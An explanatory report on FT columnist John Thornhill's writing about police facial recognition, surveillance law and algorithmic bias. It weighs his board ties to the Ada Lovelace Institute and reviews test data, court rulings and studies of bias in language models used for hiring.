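# John Thornhill on facial recognition, surveillance and algorithmic bias

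## Who is John Thornhill, and which harms of AI does he write about?

John Thornhill is the innovation editor of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper, and writes its weekly column on the effects of technology. His writing on artificial intelligence (AI) covers facial recognition software, which compares an image of a face with stored images to identify someone or confirm their identity. He has also written about biased algorithms, the flaws of the language models behind chatbots, and the more distant dangers that some researchers expect from AI. For some years while writing the column, he sat on the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that has pressed for tighter control of facial recognition in Britain.

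Thornhill joined the FT in 1989 and describes himself as an "accidental journalist", according to the podcast Media Focus. In 1994, in the aftermath of the Soviet collapse, he was the paper's Moscow correspondent. He was later Paris bureau chief, Asia editor and Europe editor, and also wrote for Lex, the FT's commentary column on companies and markets, according to *John Thornhill*, a 2025 speaker biography from the Helsinki start-up conference Slush. In London he was news editor and deputy editor.

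Thornhill gave up the deputy editorship in January 2016 to become innovation editor, a job that at first had more to do with the newspaper than with technology companies. The journalism lecturer Adam Tinworth reported in *The FT gets an innovation editor* that Thornhill would run the comment team, change how the FT commissioned and published commentary, and work with its product and data staff. Tinworth thought it sensible to have someone focused on digital change, but recalled a remark by Tim Cook of Apple that a company with an innovation department usually has something wrong with it. The job has since shifted towards subjects outside the newspaper, and Media Focus credits Thornhill with widening the paper's technology coverage.

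He also founded Sifted, an FT-backed news site about European start-ups, and is its editorial director. According to his profile at the Ada Lovelace Institute, he hosts the FT's technology podcast, Tech Tonic, and runs its Future Forum. He criticises AI and set up Sifted as an antidote to the culture of Silicon Valley, but someone who founds a publication about young technology companies is unlikely to be against technology as such. His comments on deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people) are also mixed. In the Media Focus account, he worries that they make truth and lies almost impossible to tell apart, but ends by seeing an opportunity for consumers.

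### Terms

Facial recognition software finds a face in a picture, converts measurements of its features into a string of numbers, and compares that string with those stored for other pictures. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair of faces that scores above it counts as a match. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones.

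The software can do two different jobs. In verification, it checks a face against the stored image of one person to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. In identification, it searches many stored images to find out who an unknown person is. *Countermeasures* (2022), an Ada Lovelace Institute report on the law of biometrics (technologies that measure people's bodies or behaviour), gives the examples of a school canteen that uses verification to check that the child at the till is the one whose account will pay, and a supermarket that uses identification to watch its shoppers.

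The more comparisons a facial recognition program makes, the more wrong matches it is likely to produce. Suppose that it wrongly matches two different people once in every ten million comparisons (an invented figure). Checking a lunch queue of 500 pupils takes 500 comparisons, so a wrong match is very unlikely. A street camera using the same software to check 50,000 passers-by against 10,000 stored faces makes 500 million comparisons, with 50 wrong matches expected.

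That street camera is an example of live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by in real time. A police van with cameras on its roof, parked near a railway station, scans everyone who walks past. Retrospective facial recognition starts after the event from a stored image, as when a detective compares a CCTV still of a burglar with a database of custody photographs. Nearly everyone a live system scans is under no suspicion. A retrospective search at least begins with a particular incident, although many of the people in the database had nothing to do with it.

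A live system needs a watchlist, the set of faces its operator tells it to look for. In a shop, this might be a file of people the staff suspect of stealing. A false alert occurs when the system mistakes someone else for a person on the watchlist, so a guard might approach a customer who only looks like someone in the file.

Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outcomes of an automated system that disadvantage one group of people. For example, a face scanner is biased if it fails more often on customers with dark skin. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats such inaccuracy as only part of the problem, and the part that better engineering may fix. People can also use an accurate system to discriminate, for example by over-policing a marginalised community or judging job applicants on stereotypes. The website Interface gives the example of the shop watchlist. If staff add people of colour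 to the list more readily than others, a more accurate camera will pick out those people more reliably.

Present harms are the damage that AI systems already in use do, such as wrongful stops, unfair decisions and loss of privacy. In an editorial of 7 May, The Guardian (2026) called one such harm, mistaken identity, a political issue, at a time when the police were relying more on live facial recognition and a Home Office minister was assuring law-abiding citizens that they had "nothing to fear". Long-term risks are dangers that people expect from more capable future AI, up to loss of human control or extinction. An example would be a system that runs the electricity grid and that its engineers can no longer overrule. The distinction depends on the state of the technology, not on how long the damage lasts, so a camera network that one government builds to catch thieves counts as a present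 harm even though the next government will inherit it.

### Columns and podcasts

Three pieces of Thornhill's work bear most directly on these subjects:

- 2022: an FT column on facial recognition, in which he calls for stronger law on biometric technologies.
- 2022: an FT column on foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.
- 2023: a Tech Tonic series that bears on how present harms compare with long-term risks.

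The FT keeps most of Thornhill's columns behind a paywall, but the blog Pixel Envy quoted a passage from the one on facial recognition in *It Is Now the Financial Times’ Turn to Plead for Some Kind…*. His columns need careful attribution because he gives his own opinion but also relays other people's proposals, sometimes in neighbouring sentences. On a podcast he questions guests, whose answers are evidence of their views, not his.

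### The seat at the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, an endowed British charity that funds social research, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with partners including the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The Institute's mission is to ensure that data and AI work for people and society. It runs surveys, public deliberations and legal research, and it wants to change policy as well as study it. The Institute's *Strategy 2020* (2020) lists policymakers among the audiences it needs to "engage and influence".

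It is a small organisation that spent £2.9 million and had about 26 staff in 2025, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Roughly three-quarters of the money came from the foundation's own funds and the rest from outside grants. The organisation is critical of facial recognition. The Nuffield Foundation counts the growth of facial recognition, predictive policing and generative AI among changes that happened without much consensus and in some cases without consent.

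Thornhill joined the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute after an open recruitment. He was one of four new members named in the Nuffield Foundation's announcement, *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute*. The others were the data scientist Francine Bennett, Rocio Concha Galguera of the consumer organisation Which?, and Chris Todd, a chief superintendent in West Midlands Police. In his statement, Thornhill said that the best journalism has what Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician the Institute is named after, called the "combining faculty", the ability to see what unrelated subjects have in common. He thought it informed the Institute's mission too. The appointment probably dates from late 2019, because Sir Alan Wilson was still executive chair and oversaw the recruitment, and the University of Southampton (2020) later announced that Dame Wendy Hall would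 lead the board.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's board has influence but little formal power. According to *Oversight Board*, the Institute's notice for recent applicants, members oversee strategy and performance, advise the director and suggest research questions. They have no fiduciary duties, because the board answers to the trustees of the Nuffield Foundation. Members are also expected to be "critical friends" to the Institute's executives and "active ambassadors" for the Institute, roles that can conflict. The work takes at most six days a year and carries an honorarium of £3,000. Candidates must declare conflicts of interest.

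It is uncertain whether Thornhill still sits on the Ada Lovelace Institute's Oversight Board in late 2026, but the term limits suggest that he does not. Members serve three-year terms, renewable once, so someone who joined at the end of 2019 would normally leave around the end of 2025. He does seem to have served into a second term. *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, from the Centre for Technomoral Futures, lists him among the existing members. It also gives another new member's employer as Google DeepMind, a name Google adopted in April 2023, which suggests the announcement dates from then or later. After launching its strategy for 2025 to 2028, the institute advertised for up to four new board members, which would fit the departure of the group that joined with him.

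There is some thin evidence the other way. The British Library's *Francine Bennett* describes Bennett as a current member of the Institute's board and its former interim director. She joined at the same time as Thornhill, but her time as director may have changed her term. The 2025 Slush biography does not mention Thornhill's seat, but it is only a few sentences long, so the omission means little. Thornhill stated in the facial recognition column that he was on the board, so this uncertainty does not affect that column.

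The column praised an independent report on the law of biometrics by the barrister Matthew Ryder. The Ada Lovelace Institute had commissioned the report, so Thornhill had reason to disclose his link to the institute. He did so in a parenthesis, writing "I am on the charity's board", in the passage that Pixel Envy quotes.

Thornhill's seat on the board can be read as a source of expertise. The Institute spent three years on biometrics, and a board member was well placed to follow the work. That work included a Citizens' Biometrics Council of 60 members of the public, who met in Bristol and Manchester over three rounds of workshops, as the Institute's then director Carly Kind explained in *Facial Recognition and Biometrics* (2020). Few newspaper columnists see that much evidence on one technology. The board was also not a group of campaigners. Todd had set up what the Nuffield Foundation called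 the first data science laboratory in British policing, and he spoke of both the public good such tools could do and their risks. The honorarium, if it was similar in 2022, is too small to buy a senior journalist's opinion.

The case for a conflict of interest rests on the Institute's position. In January 2020 Kind listed "advocating voluntary pause on further deployments" of facial recognition among its activities, alongside the legal review and the citizens' council. The review's brief leaned the same way. Before Ryder had taken public evidence, slides from the Ada Lovelace Institute gave the review's focus as legal and regulatory gaps and its task as recommending regulatory reform. Ryder did have his own advisory board, and a Northumbria University record, *Ada Lovelace Institute (External organisation)*, shows one member serving on it from January to September 2020. The board gave his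 independence some protection, but the Institute still chose the question. Two years later he recommended a stronger legal framework and a moratorium on live facial recognition, and a member of the Institute's board called the case "powerful" in a national newspaper.

Thornhill's conflict of interest is real but mild, and it is more about allegiance than money. He disclosed it, so readers could take it into account. But his disclosure covered only the commission and the board seat, not the Institute's earlier advocacy of a pause, which a sceptical reader would also want to know about. Even with the disclosure, his column is not an independent second opinion. Ryder's review, the Institute's *Countermeasures* and Thornhill's endorsement all appeared in 2022 and all had ties to one organisation, so together they are closer to one independent source of support for new legislation than to three.

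## Why does he want the law to restrain facial recognition, and does his case hold up?

Thornhill's column on facial recognition appeared in the same week as Ryder's review, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022) dates to 29 June 2022. In the passage Pixel Envy quotes, Thornhill wants politicians to act now to strengthen the legal framework. He reports Ryder's call for a moratorium in the meantime but doesn't say whether he supports it. He adds that similar calls from British parliamentarians and US legislators had drawn little response from national governments.

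He then lists three excuses for inaction: it is too early to legislate, it is too late, and the public does not care. He writes that "all three ring hollow," but the quoted passage does not give his reasons, so the excuses have to be judged on the evidence.

According to Biometric Update's *Ryder review calls for biometrics regulation through new comprehensive legislation*, Ryder's proposed moratorium would cover any system that searches for people in public spaces by comparing them with many stored records. It would also stop public bodies using biometrics to sort people into categories, at least until Parliament passed comprehensive legislation. He also recommended a legally binding code of practice for live facial recognition and a national ethics board that publishes its advice, and he left private use for further consideration. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's summary, he found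 that oversight was fragmented and unclear and that the regulator for police use of biometrics lacked adequate powers.

### False alerts in a crowd

Part of the case for legislation rests on the mistakes facial recognition makes and whom they affect. In an invented example, a live system scans 100,000 passers-by, including 10 people on a watchlist, and identifies 9 of those 10. It gives one false alert per 10,000 faces for four-fifths of the crowd and three per 10,000 for the remaining fifth. The larger group then receives about 8 false alerts and the smaller group about 6.

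Only 9 of the 23 alerts (39%) are right. The system is wrong about roughly one face in 7,000, but most of its alerts are wrong because the crowd contains so few wanted people. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the crowd but bears about 43% of the errors.

Moving the match threshold changes all of these figures. The table adds two more settings, also invented.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | False alerts, larger group | False alerts, smaller group | Correct alerts | Smaller group's share of false alerts |
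|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 of 10 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 7 of 9 | 60% |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 of 23 | 43% |
| Loose | 10 of 10 | 80 | 40 | 10 of 130 | 33% |

At the strict setting, almost no one is wrongly stopped, but the system misses three wanted people instead of one. The smaller group's share of wrongful stops is highest at this setting, even though each member's risk is lowest, at 6 in 100,000 compared with 200 in 100,000 at the loose setting. Someone who judged the system only by each group's share would therefore choose the setting that puts the smaller group at most risk, even if they meant to protect it.

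Real systems operate in this range. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cites a national requirement of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, which would allow almost 100 false alerts in this crowd.

### Tests for bias

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, later a prominent critic of the big AI companies, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The programs misjudged up to about 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. These rates cannot be applied to a police watchlist, because the programs were not matching one face with another. The paper is historically important because, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, it prompted the American standards agency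 NIST to start assessing differences between demographic groups in 2019.

Better evidence on British policing comes from a Home Office-commissioned test of the software behind the Police National Database, which all forces use for retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how researchers searched photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, against about 180,000 images. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513.

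Its false match rates were very unequal. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person, then the share that returned a wrong person when the right one was absent.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: black | False match: black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
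| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80 the figure for black men was only 0.4%, so almost all of the excess for black people came from women. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly good, and a blurred CCTV image could give different results.

In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone whose photograph is already in the database, not the unknown person in the CCTV still. Fairness therefore also depends on whose faces the police search for. When the National Physical Laboratory gave equal weight to each ethnic and gender group, black women made up 37% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. When it weighted the groups to match police arrests, most of which are of men, the figure fell to 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does.

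The Home Office defends the technology by saying that people check the results. Its *Summary* (2025) explains that a trained operator and then an investigating officer review each possible match, and that they must look for other evidence before acting. These checks do not always work. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. A retrospective search had suggested him as a suspect, and he spent 10 hours in a cell. His photograph was in the database because police had arrested him before and released him without charge. South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had arrested although he was only 32nd on the software's list of candidates.

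Essex Police's live system produced a different pattern. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth reported that University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police vans in Chelmsford. The cameras picked out about half of those on the watchlist and recognised black participants significantly more often than others. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) put the difference at 27%. False alerts were very rare, but four of the six people wrongly identified were black, in a sample that was one-quarter black. If errors fell at random, at least four of the six people would be black only about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, but six errors are too few to estimate a rate.

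The National Physical Laboratory (2026) then tested Apollo 4, from the same supplier, Corsight, on the dataset it had used before. The software found 89% of the people sought and gave one false match in 5,700, with a watchlist of 18,000, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Black men were again the group most often recognised, but this time the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between 89% and about half is a reason not to rely on laboratory figures alone, and Essex Police accept that conditions on site affect the results.

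Essex paused its cameras after the Cambridge study and resumed in April 2026 with the threshold at 55, at which the laboratory had found no significant bias. The force states that neither study found disproportionate false identifications, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' view, quoted by Wilding and Booth, that the four in six was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Corsight has since announced 353,000 scans without a false alert. At the laboratory's rate there would have been about 60 false alerts, though a shorter watchlist or a stricter threshold could explain much of the difference.

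### Unequal errors and unequal detection

Unequal detection affects people the police are already looking for, unlike a false alert, which affects someone they have no reason to stop. If equal numbers of black and white suspects walk past a camera that recognises black faces better, the police will arrest more of the black suspects than the white ones. They will then be enforcing the law unevenly, even though the difference in detection doesn't lead them to stop anyone innocent.

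Reducing false matches can also reduce correct matches, and by more for some groups than others. With the database software, a threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches for every group, but the correct match rate was then 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for black people. At 0.80 those rates were all about 99%, but the rate of false matches differed widely between groups. Better software may ease this conflict. With the old software, whoever set the threshold was choosing between catching more suspects and sparing more innocent people, and also deciding which groups the errors would affect most.

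So far the police have made that choice largely among themselves. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces won permission to keep using a setting they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. This episode is probably the strongest support for Thornhill's position to emerge since he wrote, because the police knew about a measurable fault in the software and the regulator did not.

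### The case for the cameras

Ministers and police chiefs argue that the technology catches dangerous people who would otherwise stay free. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), they cite fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. An officer decides whether to act on an alert.

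These arrests are a real benefit, and a moratorium would have prevented or at least delayed them. The claim about crime is weaker because it compares one area before and after the cameras were introduced, but doesn't compare it with a similar area that had none. Wilding, whose employer belongs to the civil liberties group Liberty, found in earlier local figures that crime had risen in one of the places with fixed cameras and in three of six neighbouring wards. He also found that theft was the most common offence behind facial recognition arrests. A senior officer told the High Court that arrests by traditional methods cost 53.9% more in officer time, but the calculation left out the cost of the technology.

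More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 faces. Whether the arrests justify the scanning depends on how much a scan harms someone who is not on the list, and better accuracy does not settle that question.

### The law in Britain and China

Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. Forces rely on common law powers, data protection law and human rights law, and the courts have twice examined how they use the technology. In 2020 the campaigner Ed Bridges, backed by Liberty, won his case against South Wales Police in the Court of Appeal, which found breaches of privacy, data protection and equality law. The judges thought the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.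 They did not hold that the technology was unlawful in itself. Forces stopped live deployments for nearly two years, then resumed them under more detailed policies.

The second challenge failed. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, sued the Metropolitan Police with Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. A live facial recognition system had mistaken Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist, and officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. On 21 April 2026, two High Court judges upheld the force's policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). They called the risk of racial discrimination "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial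 recognition deployment*.

The ruling weakens any claim that the police are operating outside the law. It weakens a call for better law less, because the court considered whether one force's policy was clear and foreseeable enough, not whether Parliament should set the limits. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions open. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the ruling, that the claimants planned to appeal.

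The government now accepts that new legislation is needed. It consulted from December 2025 to February 2026, and on 4 November it promised a statutory framework in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). An independent body would monitor compliance and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The police would have a statutory code of practice, with independent testing for bias, and businesses would have a separate code. The business code matters because shop watchlists are open to abuse. The Taipei Times (2026) cited a whistleblower who knew of up to 15 cases in which security staff had maliciously added innocent people to them.

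This is close to what Ryder recommended, apart from the moratorium. The Ada Lovelace Institute supports legislation, and all five permanent biometrics commissioners since 2013, the officials who oversee police use of these technologies, have called for stronger regulation. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but noted that it did not yet explain how to measure necessity and proportionality or whether the new body would have enough resources. On 17 November he was still waiting for ministers to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework.

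Ministers' reason for wanting the law differs somewhat from Ryder's. In *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, the statement opening the consultation, the policing minister presented a clearer legal framework as a way to support adoption (Jones, 2025). A statute could restrain the police or mainly give them confidence to scan more people, depending on details that the government has not published.

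Thornhill's view of China's surveillance is unknown, as no openly available text by him on the subject has come to light. Chinese authorities use facial recognition far more extensively than British ones, but China also has specific rules on it. Since June 2025 these have required organisations to show that they need the technology and to offer people another way to prove their identity. The rules still allow cameras in public places for public security, so they restrain businesses more than the police. Britain is starting its own rules with the police, and courts and regulators there can also rule against them.

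### The three excuses

The claim that it is too early has some force. A researcher told Canadian MPs, in evidence published on openparliament.ca, that the systems were improving so quickly that they would change during a moratorium. In July 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, gave a similar reason for delaying legislation, saying that the framework was still being refined to keep up with the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. But better software does not help if the police do not install it. The database was still running software released in 2020, although the maker had updated it several times since. The Home Office has tested a replacement, which forces can start using in 2027. A law that requires regular testing and leaves technical settings to a code would not have to wait for the technology to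 stop changing.

Police use of facial recognition has grown quickly. Police made nearly 20,000 retrospective searches of the national database in 2021 and now make more than 25,000 a month. Live cameras scanned 4.7 million faces in 2024 and 8.6 million in 2025, by Wilding's count.

Thornhill was right in 2022 to reject the second excuse, that it is too late, and it still fails despite that growth. Forces switched the cameras off after Bridges and in Essex, when a court or a study gave them reason to. But delay has made restraint harder. The government is paying £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, the Metropolitan Police plans fixed cameras in the West End, and 100 of its officers are trying out handheld devices, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). By the time a statute is passed, forces will have equipment, staff and arrest figures to defend.

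The third excuse is the weakest. In a survey cited by Interface, 55% of people wanted the government to restrict police use of facial recognition and 46% wanted a right to opt out, rising to 56% among ethnic minorities. The 2025–26 consultation drew 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), although the Home Office did not treat these as representative. People who care about the technology do not necessarily oppose it, and the Home Office also reports strong support for police use, alongside demand for stronger safeguards. That supports Thornhill's call for legislation more than Ryder's moratorium.

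## What does he say about biased algorithms?

Thornhill says little about bias in his openly available writing on algorithms. *Smarter machines risk creating dumber humans*, an FT column of 15 September 2022, is the main text. It was published less than three months after his column on facial recognition. It covers foundation models in general, and only one sentence explains where their bias comes from.

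### The column of September 2022

Thornhill begins with a conversation between LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at the company. LaMDA said it was not a "philosophical zombie", a being that acts like a person but has no inner life. When Agüera y Arcas asked how he could know, it replied that he would have to take its word for it. He concluded that LaMDA was "bullshitting", and Thornhill describes the technology similarly. Thornhill writes that foundation models find patterns of words in vast datasets and reproduce them on demand. He compares them to "speedy auto-complete functions" with no preferences, memory or sense of history or identity.

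By then companies were using the models in marketing, finance, research and healthcare, and Thornhill thought the critical question was how closely to control them. His evidence of the benefits comes from one supplier, the AI company SambaNova, and its client, the Hungarian bank OTP. SambaNova's co-founder, Kunle Olukotun, praises the pace of innovation. OTP planned to use the technology in its call centres and to tailor services to 17 million customers. SambaNova hosts a reprint of the column on its website.

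He then lists the harms that models can cause. Historically biased data can lead them to produce harmful outputs. They can threaten privacy by extracting details about a person and using bots to reshape that person's online image, and they can flood the internet with false information. Thornhill doesn't attribute these claims, but they come between a quotation from Carissa Véliz of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI and her comparison of fake information with counterfeit money. He is probably paraphrasing her, so the list shows what he thought worth passing on more than a view he had worked out himself.

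Good evidence of bias already existed when he wrote. Stanford HAI's *Rooting Out Anti-Muslim Bias in Popular Language Model GPT-3* (2021) describes how researchers gave GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020, the opening words "Two Muslims walk into a". According to The Next Web (2021), 66 of 100 completions contained violent language, a much higher rate than for other religions.

Thornhill also sees a tension over access to AI models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let only known users work with their models, while Meta and the research group EleutherAI shared theirs more widely. Openness helps outside experts find flaws and bias, but it also helps people who want to misuse the technology. He does not say which approach he would choose. OpenAI had told Fortune (2020) that controlled access to GPT-3 was "an effective preventative measure". Controlled access may have kept out some abusers, but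 it did not address biased answers to approved customers.

Thornhill discusses two remedies, both proposed by others. Véliz proposes randomised controlled trials before release, as for new drugs. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centred AI wanted an expert review board to set norms, share good practice and agree standard rules on access. Thornhill himself concludes, more generally, that without effective collective governance of foundation models, "it is far from clear that democracy will win". He does not say who should govern them or with what powers. He also offers no evidence about human abilities to support the warning in the headline.

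Véliz's trials would detect some harms better than others. A bank could randomly assign half its callers to an AI agent and half to a person, then compare how it treated the two groups. A trial would be much worse at detecting the damage from false information, which she compares to counterfeit money. False information spreads to people who never use the model, so the comparison group would suffer too, and the results might show little difference.

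### What has dated

The comparison with auto-complete was already a simplification in 2022 and is now misleading. Current models can work through a problem before answering, operate other software and carry out multi-step tasks. Many chatbots can store details from earlier conversations, so "no memory" is also out of date. Developers train models further on examples and ratings of good answers, which gives the models something like acquired preferences. Access has also changed. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and the main division is now between models that people use through a company's service and models that anyone can download.

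Britain and the United States still have nothing like drug approval for foundation models. The larger developers run their own tests before release and let outside evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examine some models. These tests mainly check for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour. Unlike drug trials, they rarely compare what happens to people with and without the model.

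Hiring software faces more specific rules. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) notes that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and will require providers to assess them, but legislators have postponed those duties to December 2027.

### GPT-3, hiring and the Post Office

Thornhill tried out GPT-3 for *Is AI finally closing in on human intelligence?*, which is introduced as an assessment of "the rewards — and the risks". He apparently also wrote a 2020 column titled "The astonishingly good but predictably bad AI program", but no open text has been found, so its argument is unknown.

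No Thornhill column on hiring algorithms has turned up either. The FT did publish O'Connor's *The risks of relying on robots for fairer staff recruitment*, which called the idea of unbiased robot recruiters seductive but dangerous. *Blame the politicians, not the technology, for A-level fiasco*, by the FT's editorial board, blamed politicians rather than the software for the problems with the algorithm that adjusted English pupils' exam grades in 2020. Neither piece shows what Thornhill thinks.

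One column, from January 2024, covers public services. Today in the Markets reposted it as *The bitter technological lesson of the Post Office scandal*. It concerns Horizon, the Fujitsu accounting system whose errors made honest managers of local post offices look like thieves. In 2010 a court sentenced one of them, Seema Misra, to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. By the time Thornhill wrote, courts had convicted more than 700 people in the affair, and only 93 had cleared their names.

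Thornhill accepts that all software has flaws. He complains that people appear to have hidden Horizon's flaws, that Post Office managers believed Fujitsu's assurances despite glaring evidence against them, and that the government failed to supervise the Post Office, which it owned. He concludes that organisations should listen to "the humans on the frontline of technology" more than to the back office, and that governance will matter even more as AI spreads. The column is about faulty software, not bias, but it explains more fully than the 2022 one who should have acted and how they failed.

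### How bias gets into a decision

Past decisions are one source of bias. If an employer trains a program to predict whom its managers would hire, the program learns the managers' prejudices along with their good judgment. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, thought that existing human bias was perhaps the largest cause of bias in algorithms (*Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, 2020). In the standard hiring example, Amazon trained a CV screener on past applications, most of them from men, and scrapped it after finding that it favoured male applicants.

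Deleting the applicant's sex does not solve the problem, because other details can stand in for sex. Suppose that 500 men and 500 equally qualified women applied to a firm, and that biased managers hired 100 of the men and 50 of the women. Of these applicants, 200 women and 10 men listed netball on their CVs, but the managers ignored it. About 10% of the netball players got jobs (22 of 210), compared with 16% of everyone else (128 of 790). A program trained on these records will learn to mark netball down even if it never sees anyone's sex, and it will also penalise the few men who play.

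The third source of bias is a poor choice of what to predict. *How biased algorithms perpetuate inequality* (Schellenberg, 2020) describes an American healthcare algorithm that was much more likely to select white patients than black ones for extra care. Its designers used the predicted cost of treatment as a measure of need. The health system had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm rated them as less needy. Even perfectly accurate predictions of cost would have produced this result.

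All three problems appeared in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, the system treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit and was meant to recover as much money as possible for the state. Poor and minority families are over-represented in such data because officials have watched them more closely, and an algorithm can wrongly count that attention as evidence of risk. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

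### Language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models as recruiters and found something more complicated than the simple repetition of old prejudices that Thornhill's sentence about biased data might suggest. For each of 6,006 real American adverts for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a name typical of black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

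Only the pairs with different answers show a preference. With GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, the white-sounding name won in 953 of those pairs and the black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points. An earlier experiment, which sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies, found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

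None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, two of them only marginally, and four showed no clear difference. A separate comparison of men and women gave similar results.

| Model | Gap by race, in percentage points | Gap by sex, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 towards white names | 1.92 towards men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 towards women |
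| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards black names | 2.12 towards women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues think changes in later training probably explain the reversal, and they consider a preference in either direction unfair. The evidence for the start of their trend is weak, because only one model dates from 2023. But the newer results show that nobody can infer the direction of a model's bias from the prejudices in its data.

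A test with names can also miss bias that depends on other things, such as the wording of the job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests six downloadable models with differently worded adverts. Adverts that stressed assertive qualities lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts with coded hints of exclusion lowered those of non-white candidates, by a large margin. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's sex or race. Many real applications have no such label, so these effects may be smaller in practice.

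### Are people any fairer?

Defenders of algorithms reply that the alternative is a biased person. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both the healthcare study and a 2004 experiment in which American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, he compares the two and argues that designers can change an algorithm once researchers know it has the wrong target, whereas nobody can reprogram thousands of hiring managers. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht goes further in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, arguing that prediction software is usually better than the human systems it replaces.

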